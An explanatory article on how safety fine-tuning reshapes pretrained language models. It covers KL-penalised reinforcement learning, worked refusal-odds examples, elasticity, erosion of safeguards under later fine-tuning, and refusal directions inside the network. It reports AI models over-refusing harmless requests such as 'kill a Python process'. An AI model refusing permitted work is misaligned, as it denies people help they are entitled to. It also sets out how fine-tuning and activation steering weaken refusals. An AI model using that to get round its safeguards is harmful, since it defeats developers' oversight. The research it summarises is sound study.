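# How safety fine-tuning overrides what a language model learned in pretraining, and what it costs

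## How a model is pretrained and then trained to be safe

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it from the web. They then train it on a far smaller set of examples of how it should answer people. This later training can override what the model learned earlier, sometimes where nobody intended it to. For example, programmers ask "How do I kill a Python process?" when a program has hung. Web forums are full of correct answers, and no content policy forbids giving one, but a model trained to refuse questions about killing may refuse this one too.

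In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether that year's chatbots refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "kill a Python process", which resembles "kill a person". The problem persisted in later models. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models from 2024 on 20,000 ordinary questions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but refusal rates for harmless requests that look harmful also rose, to above 20%. The study used a basic method on small models, and a commercial developer would do more to correct this side effect, so the figure does not show how often current products refuse. Without such corrections, a thousand refusal examples changed how the models treated questions that the pretraining text had answered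 plainly and often.

### What pretraining leaves behind

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web-scale text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this step trillions of times. Nobody labels any of the text as true, polite or safe. The resulting model is called the base model.

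Learning to predict text on this scale stores facts in a model's weights, because a model that has stored which country New York is in will predict sentences about New York better than one that has not. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that base models and the versions developers had trained further store simple facts like this in nearly the same places, which suggests that the base models had already learned them.

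Models also learn associations between concepts during pretraining. The word "kill" appears with violence in most text, but with processes and terminals in programming text. A base model can usually distinguish these uses by the surrounding words, but it does not keep them entirely separate. Lu and colleagues estimated how much a training step on one prompt would change the model's response to another. They found a strong coupling between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. It stayed about as strong throughout fine-tuning, so it apparently came from pretraining.

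In pretraining, a model also learns how documents continue after a question. On the web, the next text may be an answer, a joke, an insult, or more questions from the same list. A base model gives all of these some probability, depending on what kind of page the text so far resembles. If someone types the Python question into a base model, it may produce the right command, or it may continue as though it were writing a page of frequently asked questions.

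### From base model to assistant

Training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, write or generate a good answer to each, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the score. After training on enough of these pairs, the model answers a question where the base model might have continued with more questions.

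Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse, redirect or limit certain answers. In SFT, this means adding training pairs that match a harmful prompt with a refusal. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pairs made up about 5% of the mixture and led the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Without them, a model that follows instructions tends to follow harmful ones as well. When Röttger and colleagues tested the first instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which its maker had deliberately left unmoderated, it complied with even their most unsafe prompts. They also cite OpenAI's report that an early version of GPT-4 answered unsafe requests helpfully, so OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse. Both cases are from 2023, but they show that a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones,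 although users of a finished chatbot only see the two combined.

SFT shows the model only good answers, while preference training shows it better and worse answers to the same prompt. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score well. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities, because a model trained only to raise its score can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

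Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without using a reward model. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against a reference model. The preferred answer may be a refusal when the request is harmful, but it should be the command for the Python question.

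The preferences can come from models instead of people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released both the weights and the training data. For many of the preference pairs, the researchers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family. For others, they had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. After DPO, they ran a round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general chat.

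### Training against a written policy

A person or model ranking two answers needs a standard to rank them by. OpenAI publishes its standard as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. It is built around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also sets an order of authority. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, companies that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users steer the model within what both allow. The revision dropped most of the detailed style rules.

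*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star", a target towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. According to CNA, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec's new version. The company is still exploring training methods that would make models absorb the principles, so a refusal by a GPT model is weak evidence that the Spec calls for one.

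Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has the same role for the company's general-access Claude models. The current version dates from January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses. One document can therefore supply both the demonstrations for SFT and the comparisons for preference training. It contains some absolute prohibitions, such as on helping with biological weapons, but Anthropic now mostly gives reasons where it used to give rules. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) traces the change to a weakness of the first version, from May 2023: Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to unforeseen situations. The Python question is a small example, because a rule against helping people kill does not mention software and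 the model has to work out what the rule was for.

Training a model to follow a policy also depends on what it learned in pretraining. Anthropic says it uses terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" when writing about Claude because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text it was trained on. A base model that had not learned what people mean by harm would lack the concept that a policy about harm relies on.

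### How unequal the two bodies of data are

The numbers needed for a comparison are public for Olmo 3, while the makers of closed commercial models seldom release them. The figures below, from Ettinger and colleagues, are for the 7-billion-parameter version and for Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant meant for ordinary chat. The safety column is the sum of the three datasets they list under safety.

| Stage | Data | Safety prompts |
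|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents | – |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | – |
| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens | – |
| SFT | 2,152,112 prompts | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| DPO | 259,922 prompts | 26,671 (10.3%) |

Web pages make up 76.1% of the pretraining tokens, academic papers in PDF form 13.6%, and program code 6.9%. For post-training, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens across the whole Olmo 3 family, or roughly one for every 130 pretraining tokens. Only a small part of the post-training data is about safety. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) includes one safety prompt for about every 35,000 pretraining documents, but this ratio gives only a sense of scale because prompts and documents are different units.

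The number of examples that teach refusal is probably lower still. Lu and colleagues credit the researchers behind CoCoNot, one of the three safety datasets, with pairing harmless requests that look harmful with real answers, so some "safety" examples teach the model when to comply. Two other features of Olmo 3 skew the comparison the other way. Its developers started Olmo 3 Instruct from a model that had already been through a round of SFT on step-by-step reasoning, which the table omits. They also put instruction data into midtraining, where it made up about 6% of the tokens. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore trained on many questions with proper answers before post-training, so it is not the pure predictor of web text that the textbook account describes.

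Most of the safety behaviour seems to arrive early in post-training. On Ettinger and colleagues' safety tests, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 after SFT, which trained it to imitate about two million answers. It scored 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after the final stage.

### Three kinds of override

An override happens when post-training makes the model give a different answer from the one its pretraining favours. The word covers three outcomes that are easy to confuse.

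- **Suppression** withholds the knowledge. A model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, although the relevant chemistry was in its pretraining text and remains in its weights.
- **Replacement** puts a different answer in the place of the one that pretraining favours. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a model that will not explain how to smash a piñata and suggests decorating it. Many replacements are welcome: a base model may complete a popular myth the way most web pages do, where the post-trained model gives the correction.
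- **Erasure** removes the knowledge from the weights. If developers had erased the steps for producing a virus, no rewording of the question would bring them out, and the model could give them again only if somebody taught it afresh.

Suppression and erasure can look identical to a user, since both can lead to a refusal or an unhelpful answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the network or test whether the knowledge returns under other conditions. Evidence so far suggests that safety training doesn't usually erase knowledge. Du and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lee and others of a model trained with DPO to stop producing toxic language. The parts of the network that promote such language were still there, but the model had learned to bypass them. Du and colleagues later compared base and post-trained models and found that the stored facts had hardly moved, which is consistent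 with this. However, they tested harmless facts about cities, numbers and translations, which nobody had tried to train away.

A refusal may also come from a safety classifier rather than from the model's training. Many companies run this separate system alongside the model to read requests or answers and block or reroute those it flags.

### Why developers override at all

Web text contains instructions for doing harm, all kinds of abuse, and many false claims. Developers filter it before pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam and adult sites with a blocklist, then discarded pages that were too short, too long, repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. After removing duplicates, they had 9.7 billion, which they scored for quality. Such filters remove junk, but a fluent, well-formatted page of bad medical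 advice or competent bomb-making instructions can pass all of them.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not that text is true. If most pages on a subject repeat a mistake, the model learns to repeat it too, and if the text so far reads like a hostile comment thread, the model learns to continue with more hostility. A model can predict false statements even when it carries information about what is true. Du and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of base models that separates true statements from false ones, and it was much the same after post-training.

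Most developers let the model learn dangerous material in pretraining rather than try to keep it out of the corpus, because much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A toxicologist needs the same chemistry as a poisoner, and it is often on the same page. Developers then rely on post-training to control when the model reveals this knowledge. They use roughly a hundred thousand examples to shape how the model uses what it learned from several billion documents.

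## How a small fine-tuning set outweighs web-scale data

A hundred thousand safety examples can change the behavior of a model trained on billions of documents because developers rarely train on both at once. During fine-tuning, the training program measures the model's errors on the fine-tuning data alone. The web text affects the outcome only through the model's starting weights and, if developers use a KL penalty, through the reference model. One exception is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers mixed some pretraining updates into its reinforcement learning to protect its general abilities, according to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how models learn in successive stages.

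The size of the pretraining corpus matters less than its composition. If 999 of every 1,000 relevant pages answer a question and one declines to, a base model will learn odds of roughly 999 to 1. Fine-tuning has to overcome those odds, and doubling the corpus with the same mix of pages would not change them.

### Trading reward against distance

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes this contest explicit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as:

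**J = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀)**

Here x is a text that the model might produce, r(x) is its reward, π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. E[r(x)] is the average reward over the texts that π produces. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same texts. It is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to texts that were improbable under π₀. β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

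Without the penalty, the best possible model by this measure would produce only the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible model is:

**π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z**

Each text keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which takes two steps. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into:

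**J = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)**

Training cannot change the first term, since Z does not depend on π. The second term subtracts a quantity that is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. Two texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a text with zero prior probability cannot gain any.

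In their example of a perfectly narrow override, a chatbot must never curse. Its designers would set the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and scale up the probabilities of all other texts by the same factor, so those texts would keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

### A worked example

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the reference model is 999 times as likely to answer as to refuse. Let β be 0.1, and for simplicity give every answer one reward and every refusal another. Dividing the formula for refusals by the formula for answers removes Z:

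**new odds of refusing = old odds of refusing × exp(reward gap / β)**

If the reward for refusing is 1 higher than the reward for answering, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000. The odds of refusing rise from 1:999 to about 22:1, so the model refuses about 96% of the time. If the reward is only 0.5 higher, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and the model refuses about 13% of the time.

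| Reward gap in favour of refusing | Multiplier on the odds | Refusals, starting from 999 to 1 against | Refusals, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1.2% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 13% | 99.3% |
| 0.75 | 1,808 | 64% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The prior therefore matters a great deal until the reward gap is large. The model in this example answers more often than it refuses until the gap reaches about 0.69, even if the reward model consistently scores refusals higher. Doubling β has the same effect as halving the gap, so a high penalty can also preserve the pretrained behaviour.

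The last column shows why the order of the training stages matters. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and that model usually serves as the reference model. If SFT has already made refusal as likely as compliance, a gap of 0.25 is enough to produce 92% refusals. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which most of the safety behaviour was present after SFT.

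The same multiplier also makes the trained model likely to refuse a harmless question if the reward model misclassifies it as harmful. Suppose the reference model is 999 times as likely to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" as to refuse, and the reward model gives refusals a score 1 higher here too. The trained model will then refuse this question 96% of the time. Refusals would fall below 1% only if the prior odds of answering exceeded two million to one. Thousands of correct forum answers do not prevent these refusals, because they affect the refusal rate only through the prior odds.

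The formula does not carry a multiplier from one prompt to another. If the reward model scored the Python question correctly, the optimum would be to answer it, so the error must come from the reward model or from the network, which uses the same weights for both prompts. Lu and colleagues found an example of the network causing this kind of error, in which training on harmful prompts also moved the responses to similar-looking harmless ones.

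Real training only approximates this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not make the answers better by the true standard. Korbak and colleagues note that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, which their account does not explain. Both works predate today's models, but the mathematics does not depend on the model.

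Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no built-in penalty for moving away from the base model, so the model stays near its starting point only because the training is short and each step is small. SFT can erase prior odds of 999 to 1 without any explicit trade-off against what the model learned from the web.

### Elasticity

Further training may undo the effects of fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining because pretraining used much more data. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance, in which a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, and rebound, in which a more thoroughly fine-tuned model returns faster when later trained in the opposite direction.

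The theory treats training as compression. A model that predicts text well can store it in less space, since a token the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict a dataset is therefore the same as training it to compress that dataset.

Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, with each branch weighted by how often its sequence appears in the dataset. A model of limited size can store the tree only down to a certain depth. When they pool several datasets, each branch's weight in the combined tree is the average of its weights in the separate trees, with larger datasets counting for more.

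Their theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is much smaller and stands for alignment training, and D₃ is smaller still and stands for whatever fine-tuning comes afterwards. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then:

**dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)**

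The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The Olmo 3 family has about 130 pretraining tokens for every post-training token, so k would be about 130, and far higher for the safety data alone.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both springs, but the soft one stretches much more than the stiff one. Each spring represents a dataset. Its stiffness is the dataset's size, and its stretch is how far the model's distribution moves relative to that dataset. The pretraining spring is very stiff, so nearly all the stretching happens in the alignment spring.

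They tested resistance on three base models, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B. They fine-tuned each model on one of three datasets and saved three versions during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later versions, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on a general instruction dataset, the loss was 0.167 when the third version was trained on the first version's answers and 0.235 when the first was trained on the third's.

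Many of the other differences were much smaller, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so answers from an earlier version may be easier to imitate for reasons unrelated to pretraining. The consistent direction of the differences supports resistance, but the experiment does not measure how strong that resistance is.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on smaller numbers of negative ones. The models trained on the most positive reviews wrote the most positive text at first, but their output also became less positive fastest. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained distribution. They found the same pattern when they used safe and unsafe conversations instead of reviews.

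The rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text (2 to 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama result is the closest to a direct test of the theory, because it compares versions of one model with different amounts of pretraining data. But a model with more pretraining may learn faster from any new data, which would also produce a quicker initial drop. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

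### Why later training weakens safety

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Elasticity is one possible explanation, but the theorem behind it depends on three assumptions that later work gives reasons to doubt.

The theorem assumes that a model trains on all its data together, but real models train on datasets in sequence. The newest data determine every update during each stage, so order matters as well as size. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites a benchmark in which training on new tasks eroded instruction following and safety as well as general ability. The theorem may describe how alignment fades, but it does not explain how a small alignment set produced it, because such a set would have little influence if size decided how much each dataset counted.

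A second assumption, that the datasets are separate and statistically independent, fails for Olmo 3, whose midtraining already includes instruction data. Overlap matters because related examples affect each other more than unrelated ones. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive an equation for how each step of SFT changes the chance of an aligned answer. The equation weights every training example by how strongly it interacts with the prompt being tested, so two datasets of the same size can have very different effects on refusals.

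The third assumption is that all the datasets follow Pareto distributions with the same parameters. In a Pareto distribution, a few text sequences account for much of the probability. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main theoretical limitation of their work. An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the parameters should differ. They built four safety datasets from the same harmful prompts. The narrowest paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, and the next drew its refusals from a list of ten sentences. The third used ordinary safe answers written by a model, and the fourth rewrote those answers in ten styles, including poetic, witty and technical.

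Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B became safer when trained on the sets with more varied refusals. When Huang and colleagues compared equally safe models, those trained on less varied sets lost their safety faster under later training. All four sets used the same prompts, so the number of examples cannot explain the difference. Refusal taught with one stock sentence is therefore likely to last less well than refusal taught in many forms.

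Huang and colleagues also found that models rebound in both directions. Models that had learned to give bad advice quickly returned to normal after training on good advice. This is consistent with elasticity, in which a model tends to return to its original behavior whether fine-tuning made it better or worse.

In another of their experiments, reversing safety training did not fully return the model to its pretrained state. They trained copies of Gemma-2-2B to give safe answers, some for longer than others, then trained each copy further until its behaviour was back at the baseline. The copies still gave the original safe answers a higher probability than the untouched model did. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for the untouched model and −1.041 for the copy with the most safety training (closer to zero is more probable). Longer safety training left a larger trace,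 and models with a larger trace relearned safe behaviour faster. Their theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of a pull towards pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on equally large groups of harmless examples. Some groups had examples that called for large changes to the weights, and others had examples that called for moderate ones. After training on the large-change examples, Qwen was closer to its pretrained distribution (a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the moderate examples) and further from its aligned one (0.25 compared with 0.17). Llama moved in the same way. The examples with the largest effect often had very short answers, which clashed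 with the longer answers the aligned models had learned to give.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large updates pointed back towards the pretrained weights. The updates did so only in the last layer, and the correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41. Elasticity may describe where these models drifted, but how far they drifted depended on which examples the researchers chose, even when the number of examples stayed the same.

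Other explanations don't depend on dataset size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical one based on the curvature of the training loss, which is how quickly the loss's slope changes as the weights change. The first updates on a harmless task may avoid the weights that safety depends on, but the curvature then steers training towards them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by sixteen. A safeguard that looks intact early in fine-tuning could therefore fail soon afterwards.

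In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that safety training mainly connects the model's existing recognition of harmful requests to refusal, and that later training disrupts this connection. Fine-tuning on harmless examples whose updates conflicted least with safety usually reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Based on evidence from inside the network, they place the disruption mostly in the final layers.

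They also compared refusal with other abilities that models had learned from fine-tuning. This is a useful test of elasticity, because if dataset size is what matters, anything learned from a small dataset should be fragile. After further training on harmless data, a Qwen model's accuracy on science questions fell from 96.1% to 91.4%, and a Llama model's fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. Refusal declined far more in both. But both models had scored above 92% on science questions before any fine-tuning on them, so they had already gained most of this ability from pretraining or earlier post-training.

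A test on news articles is a better comparison, at least for Qwen. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 32.1 to 39.4, and later training lowered it only to 37.9, so the model kept most of what it had learned from a small dataset. The Llama model gained 1.6 points from fine-tuning and then fell below its original score. The Qwen result suggests that refusal is fragile for reasons beyond the size of the dataset used to train it, but one result on one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

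Guo and colleagues found that the damage was also easy to repair. After a short round of harmless fine-tuning, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. Ten examples are too few to teach a model from scratch what a harmful request looks like, so the models had probably kept that knowledge. The trace that Huang and colleagues measured also suggests this. Both teams worked with models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so neither result covers the largest commercial models.

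### Is alignment only superficial?

*LIMA* ("less is more for alignment"), a 2023 paper, offers a broader explanation of why so little data is enough. Huang and colleagues summarise its superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that alignment mainly changes the style of a model's output and leaves its core capabilities unchanged. On this view, fine-tuning can be small because it selects among responses the base model could already produce. The formula for KL-penalised training is similar, since it reweights existing probabilities and cannot create new ones.

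Huang and colleagues cite studies in which alignment mainly changed stylistic words and the first few tokens of a reply. Their own derivation gives a reason for the second pattern. A change at one position matters in proportion to the probability that the model generates the tokens before it. This probability is highest at the first token, which has no earlier reply tokens to depend on, and falls as the number of possible openings grows. Once a reply has begun with an apology, what the model learned in pretraining makes a refusal the likely continuation.

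Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama models that later training had made less likely to refuse harmful requests. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, cut the rate of unsafe answers by more than half in one version and almost eliminated them in another. The fixed opening contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the rest of each refusal must have come from the models.

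*Continual Learning in Transition* cites research that counts against the hypothesis. Domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as instruction tuning went on, and they declined more in larger models within a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. If fine-tuning changed only style, these abilities should have stayed level. Defenders could reply that the model still has the knowledge and has become worse at using it, but that makes a claim about capabilities hard to test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* is an attempt to make the hypothesis measurable.

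The trace that remained in Gemma-2-2B raises a different difficulty, because two models can behave alike on a safety test even when one of them retains an effect of earlier training. A change that looks superficial in the output may therefore go deeper in the weights. Huang and colleagues advise developers not to judge alignment by behaviour alone, and add that durable alignment probably requires a broader change to the model's distribution than the limited fine-tuning they studied produced.

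Post-training has also grown since 2023, and stages such as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on mathematics and code aim to improve the model's abilities as well as its style. The hypothesis is more plausible for refusals, because the base model can already write one and has learned something about what people consider harmful. Safety fine-tuning then has to change which response is more likely, and in the worked example a modest difference in reward is enough to overcome odds of 999 to 1.

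## What safety training changes inside the network

If safety training mainly changes which response is more likely, most of the network should look the same before and after it. Researchers can check this on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They run the base model and the post-trained model on the same text and compare their internal computations.

### Activations and directions

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each of the model's layers adds to that vector. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds information that it computes from the token's own vector. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3-8B, it has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

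Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. To find one, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

**direction = mean activation on set A − mean activation on set B**

Researchers can use the direction as a probe, which classifies a new prompt by how far the prompt's activation lies along that direction. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations as it runs, then check whether its output changes.

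Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

### Stored facts stay where they were

Du and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, which replaces one activation at a time and records the effect on the answer. They asked models to label statements as true or false, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". For each pair they ran the model three times:

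1. They ran the true statement and saved the activation at every layer and token.
2. They ran the false statement and saved its activations too.
3. They ran the false statement again, but replaced a single activation with its counterpart from the true one.

If the third run moves the model's answer from "false" towards "true", as scored by log[P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)], the replaced activation carried information the model needed to classify the statement. Repeating the third run for every layer and token, and averaging over many pairs, gives a map of which activations affect the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important ones were at the subject of the sentence (the city), the object (the country) and the last token.

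The maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B were nearly identical, with correlations from 0.9805 to 0.9978 across seven datasets. The highest correlation came from a dataset of facts taken from post-training data, so the match does not depend on testing facts that post-training didn't cover. The correlations are probably slightly inflated, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so places that matter in neither model count as agreement. Single points on the maps still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

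They also moved activations between the two models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the base model's representations of facts and added new ones that the base model could not use.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones also carried over from the base model to the instruct model. On statements about cities, a probe built from the instruct model's own activations classified 94.7% correctly, and one built from the base model's activations classified 95.9% correctly. Steering the instruct model with the base model's direction changed its answers about as effectively as steering it with its own direction.

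### Bypassing toxic components

Training can stop a model from expressing something it learned even when that knowledge stays in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows how the DPO-trained model described earlier bypasses its toxic components. That model was GPT2-medium, which is far smaller and older than today's chatbots.

Their explanation depends on how an MLP block works. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

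**MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)**

Here x is the incoming activation, and each value vector vᵢ has a matching key vector kᵢ. The function σ makes mᵢ large when x points in a similar direction to kᵢ and close to zero otherwise. When active, each value vector makes certain words more likely.

To find the value vectors that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of them promoted insults and obscenities. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the most toxic of these vectors from the final layer lowered the score to 0.305, which is good evidence that such vectors contribute to toxic output.

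DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, yet it hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But those vectors became less active, because small changes across many earlier MLP blocks together shifted x away from the toxic keys. The model kept its ability to promote toxic words but seldom reached the state that triggered it.

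DPO suppressed toxic wording through small changes spread across the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains why the changes were so small and widespread. For contrast, they cite a study of fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, where the changes were concentrated in the late layers. That kind of fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty. They did not test their explanation by training without the penalty. The result shows one way DPO can work, but toxic wording is a simpler target than knowledge of how to do something dangerous, so it is still unclear whether large chat models suppress such knowledge in the same way.

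### A direction for refusal

A chat model must also produce refusals, which are a new kind of response rather than just the absence of a toxic one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each user message to mark where the message ends and the answer begins. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations at those tokens separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then took the difference between the averages. This gave them a set of candidate directions, from which they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

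Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally listed them. With the direction added, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The same direction caused refusals across 100 unrelated everyday instructions.

Du and colleagues repeated the procedure on base models and got a very different result from the one for truth. The base model's refusal direction had a low cosine similarity with those of the post-trained models. The instruct model refused every harmless prompt when its own refusal direction was added, but only 8% of them when the base model's direction was added.

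The base model's refusal direction carried over better to a second post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and still produced 85% refusals there. Different organisations trained the two versions on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to a particular training stage. Some refusal behaviour was already present before post-training. The base model answered 21% of harmful prompts with refusal phrases, and steering it along its own refusal direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%.

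### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

Steering may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then supply a reason. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. This comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones.

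To separate the effects of harmfulness and refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined mistakes in which models had answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. In three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, they compared the activations for these requests with the average activations for correctly handled requests.

At the last token of the user's message, the mistakes clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmless request that the model went on to refuse looked like other harmless requests. At the last of the fixed tokens that follow the message, they clustered by whether the model refused, so the same request looked like a refused harmful one.

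A steering experiment supports the distinction. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model answered yes when steered along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when steered along the refusal direction. If refusal steering had made the model represent the request as harmful, the answer should have changed to yes. The second explanation of the yoga answer therefore looks more likely.

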